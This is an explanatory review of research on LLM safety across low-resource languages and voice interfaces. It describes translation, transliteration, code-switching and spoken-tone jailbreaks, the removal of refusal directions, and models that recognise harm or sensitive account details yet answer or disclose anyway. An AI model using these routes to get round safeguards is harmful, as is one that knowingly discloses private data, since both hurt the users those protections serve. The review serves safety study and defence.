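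Both studies may be right about the prompts they tested. People translated MultiJail by hand, so few bad translations could affect the result. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate, and the gibberish in isiXhosa and isiZulu suggests that poor translation made those attacks less effective. An attacker who speaks the language would do better than a machine-translated test implies.

### The judge

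Paying people to read every answer isn't feasible in a study of this size, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade them. As a check, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same answers. With Claude as the grader, the harmful rate for GPT-4o mini rose by nearly half, from 6.6% to 9.7%, and the rate for one configuration of Grok 4.1 rose from 28.8% to 32.7%.

Using one judge throughout a study removes most of this problem if the judge is equally good in every language, but GPT-5.2 may not be. Its agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.96 in English and 0.73 in Bengali. However, each figure is based on only 30 answers, and agreement in Swahili was perfect.

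The choice of judge matters even more in *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark for West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The judge was a short program that searched each answer for English phrases such as "I can't" and also counted answers under 20 words as likely refusals. Faruna acknowledges that the program would therefore count a longer refusal written in Yoruba as a harmful answer.

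The requests also differed in framing, with the English ones stating the aim bluntly and the others presenting it as folklore, history or drama. This usefully tests whether a model recognises harm in a natural local setting, but it can't show how much of the fall in refusals is due to language. There were only 14 requests per language, so the 35% refusal rate for Igala is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 65%. Faruna's summary score is also wrong. It should give the share of English refusals lost, which is 61% for Igala, but the published 0.55 is the difference between the English rate of 90% and the Igala rate of 35%. *LSR* is a good reason to test Igala properly, but it doesn't establish the size of the gap.

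### Where a gap is well supported

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, avoided two of these problems. Native speakers wrote the Hausa requests, and the English versions had the same framing. The requests covered harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and tampering with electricity meters. Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that such local harms are often missing. Said and Sani phrased each of 60 requests in four time frames, such as a question about the past, and sent all 240 versions in each language to three leading models of late 2025.

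| Model | Safe in English | Safe in Hausa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% | −14.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% | +2.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% | +7.5 points |

GPT-5.1's drop is too large to be due to chance. It was larger still for direct requests in the present tense, where the share of safe answers fell from 61.7% to 30.0%. The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. Said and Sani also report, as a conditional rate, that 18 of GPT-5.1's safe English answers became unsafe in Hausa. This can't be right, because GPT-5.1 gave 109 safe answers in English and only 74 in Hausa. At least 35 of the 109 must have changed, or 32%, which is within the range Migone reports.

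There is also good evidence of a gap in some smaller models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a home computer, gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. When the same requests were made in five other languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers, or 9.3% of the total for those languages. Rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Excluding translations on which two translation systems disagreed changed the rate for any language by at most 2.4 points, so bad translation doesn't account for the gap. However, the model that judged the answers was very small, and nobody checked how well it worked outside English.

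In other models, the gap is negligible. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives attack success rates for translated requests on several leading open models. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 0.6% or lower in Albanian, Amharic, Arabic, Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Bengali, Bosnian and Bulgarian, so it can't exceed the English rate by more than 0.6 points in any of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss stayed at 2.4% or below in the same nine languages. But Olmo-32B reached 25.1% in Bengali and 25.8% in Albanian, and only 7.8% in Amharic, perhaps because it understands less Amharic.

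The amount of training text in a language does not reliably predict how weak a model's safeguards will be in it. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents on multi-turn tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, although French is one of the best-resourced languages. Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu than in English.

The gap is well supported for GPT-5.1 in Hausa and for Llama 3.1 8B in several languages, but it is absent or reversed for Grok on MultiJail and for the Qwen model. Migone's figures suggest that many refused requests still get through when translated, but they don't reliably show which models are worst. Developers have since replaced most of the commercial models tested, so a current model needs its own measurement in each language.

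That measurement should include harmless requests. Said and Sani attribute Claude's better score in Hausa to refusals caused by uncertainty. If they are right, Claude may also refuse more of the ordinary questions that Hausa speakers ask. The study couldn't detect this because all 60 of the study's requests were harmful.

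## Why refusals do not carry over between languages, and training that helps

A model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Hausa, either because it doesn't detect that the Hausa request is harmful or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. The user sees the same answer in both cases, but the first failure calls for teaching the model more Hausa, while the second calls for a stronger link between detecting harm and refusing. To tell the two apart, researchers examine the numbers inside the model while it processes the request.

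### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Researchers usually represent a request by the activations of its last token, because by then the model has processed the whole request. These numbers work like coordinates, so each request is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

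To find a direction for harm, they run a few hundred harmful and harmless requests through the model, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract:

direction = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

A request's harmfulness score is how far it lies along this direction. In a toy model with two numbers per token, suppose harmful requests average (6, 3) and harmless ones (2, 3). The groups differ only in the first number, so a new request at (5, 1) scores 5, closer to the harmful average of 6 than the harmless average of 2.

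A direction can separate the two groups without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers can remove the direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, or they can add more of it. If removing the direction stops the model from refusing, and adding more makes it refuse harmless requests, the direction drives refusal. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in English in 2024.

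Many studies use the same subtraction to find a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, so the two names often refer to the same thing. The two directions can differ, however, because a model may detect that a request is harmful without refusing it.

### A refusal direction that languages share

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 other languages to test whether the English refusal direction also works in them. When they removed this direction from the activations, refusals largely disappeared in all the languages that had been well protected. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as well, raising the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more. These languages therefore seem to share one refusal mechanism.

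Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut harmful answers to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues suggest that translation can get past a shared refusal mechanism because harmful and harmless requests overlap more outside English, which weakens the signal that should trigger refusal. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though Llama answered only 3.5% of the harmful German requests. Overlap, at least as this score measures it, can't be the whole explanation.

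Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested three more languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered.

| Language | Normal model | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
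| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

The English direction affects all three languages, but adding it protects Bashkir and Tajik much less than Belarusian. Ivanova also extracted directions from Bashkir and Tajik and concluded that they don't reliably control refusal in any language. This conclusion is too strong for Tajik, whose direction is weak but does have an effect. Removing it raised harmful answers from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian.

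The Bashkir direction most closely resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, well after layer 30, which Ivanova used for English. A test at one fixed layer could therefore miss a signal that exists elsewhere in the model.

### Does the model recognise the harm?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models usually represent harmful requests in low-resource languages as harmful, even when they fail to refuse them. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

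Aziz and colleagues then built a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a random harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. Random scoring would give 50%, so the models clearly distinguished the two groups, even in languages where they rarely refused.

The overall level of the scores differed between languages. Suppose that English requests average 10 if harmful and 2 if harmless, and that the model refuses anything above 6. If Khmer requests average 5 and 0, the harmful ones still score higher than the harmless ones, but few score above 6. Consistent with this, adding the direction restored many refusals, and lower-resource languages needed a larger amount.

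*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports bleaker results for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen). Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also rewrote them to suit local culture. For each language, the researchers calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, then measured its size along the English direction as a share of the English difference.

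English retains 100% of its own signal by definition. At layer 16 in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the translated prompts retained between −7.4% and 8.6% of the English signal, except for Swahili in Llama, which retained 27.3%. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar figures.

A small retained signal is compatible with Aziz and colleagues' result. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 points on average in English and by 0.8 in Twi, so Twi retains 8% of the signal. If Twi scores typically vary by only 0.2 points within each group, harmful prompts will nearly always score higher than harmless ones. If they vary by 2 points, a harmful prompt will score higher only about 61% of the time. The retained percentage doesn't show how much scores vary within each group.

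The negative figures, which mean that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, are harder to reconcile. Both papers cover Amharic and Swahili in Llama and Qwen2.5. Oppong and colleagues report a negative figure for three of these four combinations of language and model, whereas Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in every language.

The studies might disagree over Llama because they used different layers, 10 and 16. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction had the most effect, which was layer 10 in Llama and 15 in Qwen. The layers used in Qwen were only one apart, so the disagreement there is more likely to come from different prompts, or from averaging the direction over ten languages instead of taking it from English alone.

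Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence that the direction matters, because they changed it and observed the effect on refusals. Oppong and colleagues describe their own evidence as correlational. They too suggest that models encode the harm without connecting it to refusal, partly because translated and culturally adapted prompts looked almost identical inside the models. But they compared both versions with the same harmless prompts, so the similarity could reflect a shared topic. Native speakers also found several models weak in Twi and Amharic, which suggests that the models never understood some harmful requests.

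Topic may also be a problem for Aziz and colleagues. Their harmful requests come from attack collections and their harmless ones from everyday instructions, so a direction might partly separate subjects such as weapons from subjects such as recipes. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reduced this problem in *Minionese*, a benchmark that pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of training text.

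In the first three tiers, which include Hindi and Turkish, simple classifiers trained on the activations had at least an 85% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless twin. In Yoruba and Zulu, their performance fell almost to chance in the later layers. The direction of the harm signal also differed from the English one, by 40 to 65 degrees even in the top tier and by nearly 90 degrees in the lowest, which means the two were almost unrelated there.

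Both explanations are therefore probably right, but for different languages. In languages that a model understands fairly well, the harm signal is often too weak, or at too wide an angle, to trigger refusal. In the least-resourced languages, the model partly fails to recognize the harm. Swahili doesn't fit neatly, because Ifebi and colleagues put it in the third tier but found that it behaved more like the fourth. All these measurements come from open models of at most 14 billion parameters, and outsiders can't examine the activations of leading commercial models in the same way.

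### Transliteration and code-switching

*Minionese* also tests changes to requests other than translation. Transliteration writes a language in another script, such as Korean in Latin letters. Code-switching mixes languages within a sentence. In this benchmark, only the words that make the request harmful are in the other language, and the rest is in English. "Translationese" is text translated from English into another language, back into English, and then out of English again.

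With plain translation, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded about 8% of the time in top-tier languages and over 70% of the time in the lower two tiers. Translationese was more effective in some middle-tier languages, raising Llama's rate in Hindi from 15% to 48%.

Transliteration had opposite effects depending on the script. Its success rate against Llama reached 99% for Korean and 97% for Chinese but fell to zero for French and Scottish Gaelic, which already use the Latin alphabet. Code-switching was less sensitive to the choice of language. In Yoruba, its success rate was 82% against Llama and 62% against Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use.

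Some of these successes may not be harmful answers. Ifebi and colleagues' *Minionese* counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, after removing those that were very short, corrupted or in an unexpected language. A fluent but confused reply to Korean in Latin letters would therefore count. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* suggests that such replies are common. It added a "confused" label, which applied to around 30% of the answers that Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, gave to code-mixed harmful prompts. A test with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would have rated the model 96% safe, whereas *Minionese* would count the same confused answers as successful attacks.

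*Minionese*'s figures for Qwen also contain an error. Transliterated Yoruba has a success rate of 0%, reported as 38 points below English, so the English rate should be 38%. But transliterated Russian is reported as 48 points below English, which would require an English rate of at least 48%.

Ifebi and colleagues propose that transliteration destroys the harm signal and that code-switching disrupts how the model identifies the language. They plot harm recognition only for plain translation, so both explanations are still hypotheses. Code-switching may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model understands the English part of the sentence, which asks for help, better than the part that makes the request dangerous.

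### Recalibrating activations without retraining

If a model already registers harm in Khmer but scores it too low, a developer could correct the score while the model runs. Aziz and colleagues built such a correction in three steps:

1. They trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages.
2. They adjusted its threshold for each low-resource language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples.
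3. While the model answered, they added the harmfulness direction if the classifier flagged the request and removed it otherwise.

The model's own weights don't change. The table averages the results over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
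| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |

Gemma and Llama gained a lot of protection with little extra over-refusal. Over-refusal rose more in Qwen, which refused nearly half of all harmless requests in Yoruba, up from 40%. Llama needed the local examples, because without them the correction made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The correction slowed the models by no more than about 2%. Aziz and colleagues also report that it preserved general ability, but their evidence is weak. They used a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 25%, and the models scored only 23% to 35% on it before the correction, so they had little measurable ability to lose.

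The remaining failures also show the limits of the "action failure" diagnosis. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful requests that the classifier had missed, while in Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had flagged and the model answered anyway.

Only someone who controls the running model can use this method. A developer can add it to a hosted service, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out or remove the refusal direction.

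### Training other languages to match English

Another approach changes the model's weights. Ordinary preference training shows the model a good and a bad answer to the same request and makes the good one more likely. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this works poorly with machine-translated answers, which are often clumsy or wrong. Their method instead uses the model's behaviour in English as the target.

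They define a reward gap, which measures how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

gap = log P(safe answer) / its length − log P(unsafe answer) / its length

Dividing by length stops long answers from looking unlikely just because they have more words. Llama 3.1 8B's average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Per token, this makes the safe answer about 4.9 times as likely as the unsafe one in English, but only about 5% more likely in Swahili. Training then minimises

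(β × gap in Swahili − gap in English)² + change in the English activations

where β is a scaling factor. The first term pulls the Swahili preference towards the English one, request by request, and the second protects what the model already does in English.

With 100 English examples and their translations into six languages, the method cut Llama's average attack success rate on MultiJail, the set of 315 requests described earlier, from 31.9% to 6.0%. In Swahili, the rate fell from 37.8% to 10.8%, whereas a standard form of preference training on the same data left it at 37.1%. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap as the target instead of the English one, the average rose to 44.5%.

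MPO still needs training examples in each language it protects. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *LASA*. They found that the same question in different languages produces similar activations in a model's middle layers, while earlier and later layers group text by language. They trained a small add-on to detect harm from middle-layer activations, then trained the model to use the add-on's output when answering.

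All the safety training was in English, Chinese and Korean. Qwen2.5 7B answered 56% of harmful Swahili requests before either MPO or LASA, 46% after MPO and 13% after LASA. The add-on's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general knowledge of Swahili, as expected if the method can only use what the model already understands.

Neither result settles whether the training causes over-refusal. Both teams checked for side effects with tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation, and scores changed little. But these tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so a model could start refusing them with little effect on its scores.

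### Training data from templates

Well-protected models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, which makes it harder for developers to produce safety data in many languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a workaround in which a model first replaces the harmful words in a prompt with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. The remaining template is harmless, so a model will translate it, and a later step fills the blanks in the new language.

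Filling a template with generic harmful words produces a translated attack, and filling it with harmless words produces a matching request that the model should answer. For a third version, a model chooses words using a "cultural card", an automatically written list of local groups, events and institutions. Other models check the results. The training part of the dataset, called MSafeTemp, grew from 2,500 English prompts into versions in 44 languages.

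The researchers trained several small models first on example answers and then on preferences between each model's own answers. The table compares each instruction-tuned model before and after both stages. Attack success and the first over-refusal column come from multilingual prompts that the researchers built from a separate set of English prompts. OR-Bench is an outside test of harmless requests that sound harmful.

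| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal, matched requests | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 34.6% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 38.4% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 49.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 24.8% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

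Attack success fell for every model, and languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it. Both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo became much more cautious on the matched requests. Llama barely changed on those but refused five times as many OR-Bench requests as before, perhaps because its training included harmless requests made from similar templates but none like those in OR-Bench. The researchers judged about 20% of OR-Bench to be harmful, so the ideal refusal rate on it isn't zero.

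Every model scored 7 to 16 points lower in mathematics. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data they mixed in was partly responsible. If so, better data might avoid some of the loss.

### Is translated English data enough?

English data alone is sometimes enough for related languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) took two Llama 3.1 models from which others had removed the refusal direction and retrained them to refuse, using either English examples or examples in 12 European languages. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with English alone, with an average attack success rate of 2.5% compared with 3.5% after multilingual training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rate after English-only training was 5.1% overall and 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 0.5% and 1.5% after multilingual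 training.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient, but their multilingual set was also twelve times as large, so some of the larger model's improvement may come from the extra examples and not the extra languages. Even Slovenian has far more training text than Twi or Igala, so the Swahili results from *LASA* are more relevant to those two languages. Qwen2.5 7B still answered 44% to 57% of harmful requests in Swahili across six standard training methods that used English, Chinese and Korean.

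Translating the English examples into the target language helps much more, as MPO's results in Swahili show. But translated examples cover only the harms that English speakers thought of. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, prompts with local names and institutions were worse than plain translations at breaking most models, but they exposed different weaknesses. When the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only these details, about 45% of the failures that appeared with just one version appeared only with the local one. Translated data is therefore a good start for a language with no safety training, but a developer who uses nothing else will miss some harms specific to that language's speakers.

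The harmless examples need checking by local speakers even more than the harmful ones. When safety experts fluent in 11 of the languages reviewed a sample of MSafeTemp, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A model trained on the disputed "harmless" examples may learn to answer requests that a local speaker would consider dangerous, and a test that uses them may score a sensible refusal as a mistake.

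## Voice: spoken requests and spoken replies

Safety training on written Igala helps someone who depends on voice only if the refusals it teaches also work on spoken requests. Most studies of speech use English, the language in which written safeguards are most developed, so the safeguards may work less well for an Igala speaker than those studies suggest.

### Two designs, and where a safeguard can sit

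In the older design, called a cascade, one program turns speech into text, a language model answers in text, and another program reads the answer aloud. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that transcription removes tone, accent and emotion, and adds mistakes. But the design has a large safety advantage because the model reads and writes ordinary text. Its refusal training applies as it does to typed requests, and a text classifier can check the transcript before the model answers and the answer before the user hears it.

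Newer models take in sound directly. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*. An encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with any text. Such a model can detect that a speaker is crying or that somebody else is in the room.

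This design produces no intermediate transcript. To keep using text classifiers, a developer has to run a speech recogniser beside the model, and the classifiers then check only the words. If the recogniser transcribes a request wrongly, the classifiers check something different from what the model received. The developer can also add a classifier that analyses the sound itself, or rely on the model's own refusals.

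### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early set of safeguards for a model that takes in sound directly. OpenAI transcribed both the user's speech and the model's, ran its existing text classifier over the transcripts, and blocked replies in the most serious categories. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent material more strictly in speech than in text, because such material may have more effect when spoken. GPT-4o had occasionally imitated the user's voice during testing, so another classifier analysed the sound of the replies and ended the conversation if the voice differed from the approved one.

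To test whether GPT-4o refused spoken requests, OpenAI converted its existing written tests to audio with a text-to-speech program, then graded the text of the model's answers. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers for 95% of typed requests and 93% of spoken ones, so the unsafe share rose from 5% to 7%. OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over well from text to speech.

Reading old tests aloud takes little effort and keeps the wording the same in both channels, but it mostly measures how the model responds to a clear artificial voice. OpenAI tried voices based on 27 English speakers from many countries and found no difference in safety behaviour. It said the method could miss the effects of intonation, background noise and cross-talk. It also had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions weakened the safeguards, but it gave no figures.

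### OpenAI's 2026 voice models

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. These models listen and speak at the same time, so a safeguard can't wait for the user to finish. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. It can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken warning, show support resources as text, or end the call. GPT-Live passes complex work to other OpenAI models, whose own safeguards then apply.

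Support resources shown on a screen are little use to someone who chose voice because they can't read. A blind user's screen reader could read them aloud, but it might talk over the conversation, as screen readers did with audio CAPTCHAs.

OpenAI built two new tests for these models, one using recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations and the other using artificial speech based on the company's safety policies. Both concentrate on cases that the previous voice models handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often failures happen in normal use. The new models generally did as well as the old ones or better. The exceptions were on the real recordings, where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88, and the mini model scored 0.95 on sexual content, down from 0.97. Neither drop was statistically significant.

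These tests improve on reading old tests aloud, but they compare new voice models with old ones, so they can't show whether speaking is less safe than typing. They also cover only disallowed content, so they don't measure over-refusal. OpenAI says that it transcribed the real recordings before generating replies, which leaves it unclear whether GPT-Live received the sound or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test lost the tone and noise that make real recordings valuable.

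Testing in only one language leaves another gap in coverage. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announces a live translation model that accepts speech in more than 70 languages. Testing only in English would miss weaknesses that appear only in other languages.

### Plain harmful requests

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented each harmful request as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds, in English and Chinese. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the requests in English text and 92.1% in clean speech. The open models all refused more than 91% in text, and their refusal rates changed little with speech.

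GPT-4o-Audio, the OpenAI model in the study, also refused more than 91% of spoken requests. But it couldn't take text-only input, so there was no typed score to compare with the spoken one. The finding that speech doesn't weaken refusals in closed models is therefore based on Google's models.

Two other studies also found few harmful answers to plain spoken requests. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reported typical attack success rates for a neutral voice of 1.0% on GPT-4o Realtime and 4.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) graded answers from five models between 0 and 1 for how specific and convincing the harmful help was. Answers to plain requests averaged 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech, but the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 10% in text to 26% in speech. Many of the additional replies must have neither refused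 nor helped much, like GPT-4's confused answers in Hmong.

Smaller, older models did worse. Aloufi and colleagues excluded requests that the model had misunderstood, so that a failure to understand would not count as safe behavior. They still found that switching from text to speech reduced safety by about 31% in relative terms for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal.

### Jailbreaks read aloud

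An attacker would rarely stop at a plain request. Chen and colleagues used three automated methods to write jailbreaks, then had a text-to-speech program read them aloud. The table shows the average harm score across the same five models.

| Method | Written | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |

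Four attacks that other researchers designed specifically for audio scored between 0.23 and 0.62. The written jailbreaks worked well in speech but better in writing, so someone who can use both channels gains little from speaking.

Chen and colleagues explain this by how the models learn to process sound. Training pushes the encoder and projector to represent a spoken sentence much as the model represents the same sentence in writing. If the two representations are close, the model should behave similarly. They express this as a limit:

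|P(harmful answer to speech) − P(harmful answer to text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

Here δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's internal states differ between the two channels. It is zero when the states are identical, as in a cascade that transcribes perfectly. When δ is 2 or more, the limit reaches 100 percentage points and so rules nothing out.

For PAP on Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the estimated δ was 0.02. The square root of half that is 0.1, so the score should change by at most 0.10, and it fell from 0.84 to 0.75. For AutoDAN-Turbo, the estimate was 0.22, which limits the change to 0.33, and the score fell by 0.25. For ReNeLLM, the estimate was 3.33, which is too large to limit the change. ReNeLLM's prompts depend on detailed formatting, and much of it is lost when a program reads them aloud. These estimates come from only about a hundred requests per method, so the close fit for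 PAP may be partly luck.

The argument also holds for InteractiveOmni, which connects sound and text poorly. Its estimates were above 3 for all three methods, and its PAP score fell from 0.83 in writing to 0.35 in speech. Its poor understanding of speech protected it from attacks, much as poor understanding of isiXhosa protected some models in the language tests.

The same limit applies to refusals, so "curse" describes only half of the effect. Chen and colleagues found that plain harmful requests could also have a low δ, and the models refused those in both channels. If they are right, better safety training in text should also protect speech, and a model that understands speech better should benefit more.

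In *VoxSafeBench*, long conversations that gradually weakened the models' safeguards cut refusal rates in text to below 15% for most models, while refusals held up somewhat better in speech. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models are more inclined to help in text and give longer, more detailed answers there.

### Does tone of voice matter?

Yu and colleagues tested whether a speaker's delivery affects a jailbreak's success. They took written prompts that hide a harmful request inside a story, then generated recordings of them in a neutral voice and in five styles, such as authoritative or friendly. The table averages the attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests. I calculated the averages for the written prompts and for the five styles from the separate results.

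| Model | Written | Neutral voice | Average of five styles | Best style for each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 42.5% | 48.1% | 55.1% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 80.3% |

For OpenAI's model, a styled voice added 7 points on average to the neutral voice's result, and 12 points if the attacker knew the best style for each set. For Gemini, the average effect was zero. The best-style column overstates the effect of tone, because the highest of five results will usually beat the neutral one even if style has no effect. Yu and colleagues' summary comparison has this problem. It lists 57.9% for the authoritative style on one set, but their detailed results show 53.7% for that style and 57.9% for a different one.

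Only 13% of the failed spoken attacks on Qwen ended in a refusal. In the rest, the model broke off early or repeated itself, so its lower attack success rates in speech are not a sign of better safeguards.

Tone had very little effect without the story. An urgent voice raised the success rate of plain requests from 1.0% to 1.6% for GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% for Gemini. With 300 requests, that is about two extra harmful answers for the first model and four for the second. In a check with human speakers, the success rate against GPT-4o was 50% in writing, 45% in a plain voice and 55% in an authoritative one, but the check used only 20 prompts, so these differences amount to one or two prompts. Tone seems to strengthen a jailbreak that already works, at least on these older models, but it hardly helps a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

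### Private information

Gemini 3 Pro refused more harmful requests in speech, but it was much worse at protecting private information. *VoxSafeBench* gave models account numbers, passwords and similar details, then asked the models to repeat, format, check or save that information. A second test asked models to put sensitive facts about a person, such as a health condition, into notes or posts. The table shows how often each model disclosed the information.

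| Model | Account details, text | Account details, clean speech | Personal facts, text | Personal facts, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9% | 77.7% | 8.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 89.8% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6% | 69.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8% | 62.9% | 25.1% | 14.4% |
| Mimo-Audio | 81.2% | 74.9% | 45.3% | 35.3% |

Switching to speech removed most of Gemini 3 Pro's protection for account details. The three open models had little protection to begin with, so they disclosed these details at a similar rate in both channels. Varied voices and background sounds raised Gemini 3 Pro's disclosure rate only a little further, to 81.2%, so most of the increase came from the switch to speech.

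When researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash whether English recordings contained sensitive account details, it was right 98.0% of the time, yet it disclosed the details in 88.8% of the same recordings. Mishearing therefore doesn't explain the disclosures. The model detected the problem and answered anyway, as also happens with harmful requests in some languages.

Some of these disclosures are harmless. Under the benchmark's rules, a model should never restate an account number, even to the person who just supplied it. But a blind customer who dictates a number and asks to hear it back may want to check it. The large difference between Gemini's speech and text results is still an inconsistency, but the speech figure overstates the danger to such a user, and the text figure may include some over-refusal.

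### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) for a task such as answering customer calls. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested how fine-tuning on harmless recordings affects refusals. From a set of ordinary spoken questions and answers, they selected the quarter worded most like harmful prompts. They trained two models on this material, once as audio and once as transcripts, then gave each version 520 harmful spoken requests.

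| Model | Harmful answers before | After audio training | After text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

Training on audio made Audio Flamingo 3 less safe, while training on the same material as text made it safer. Both kinds of training made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and text had the larger effect. Audio training is therefore not always more dangerous than text training.

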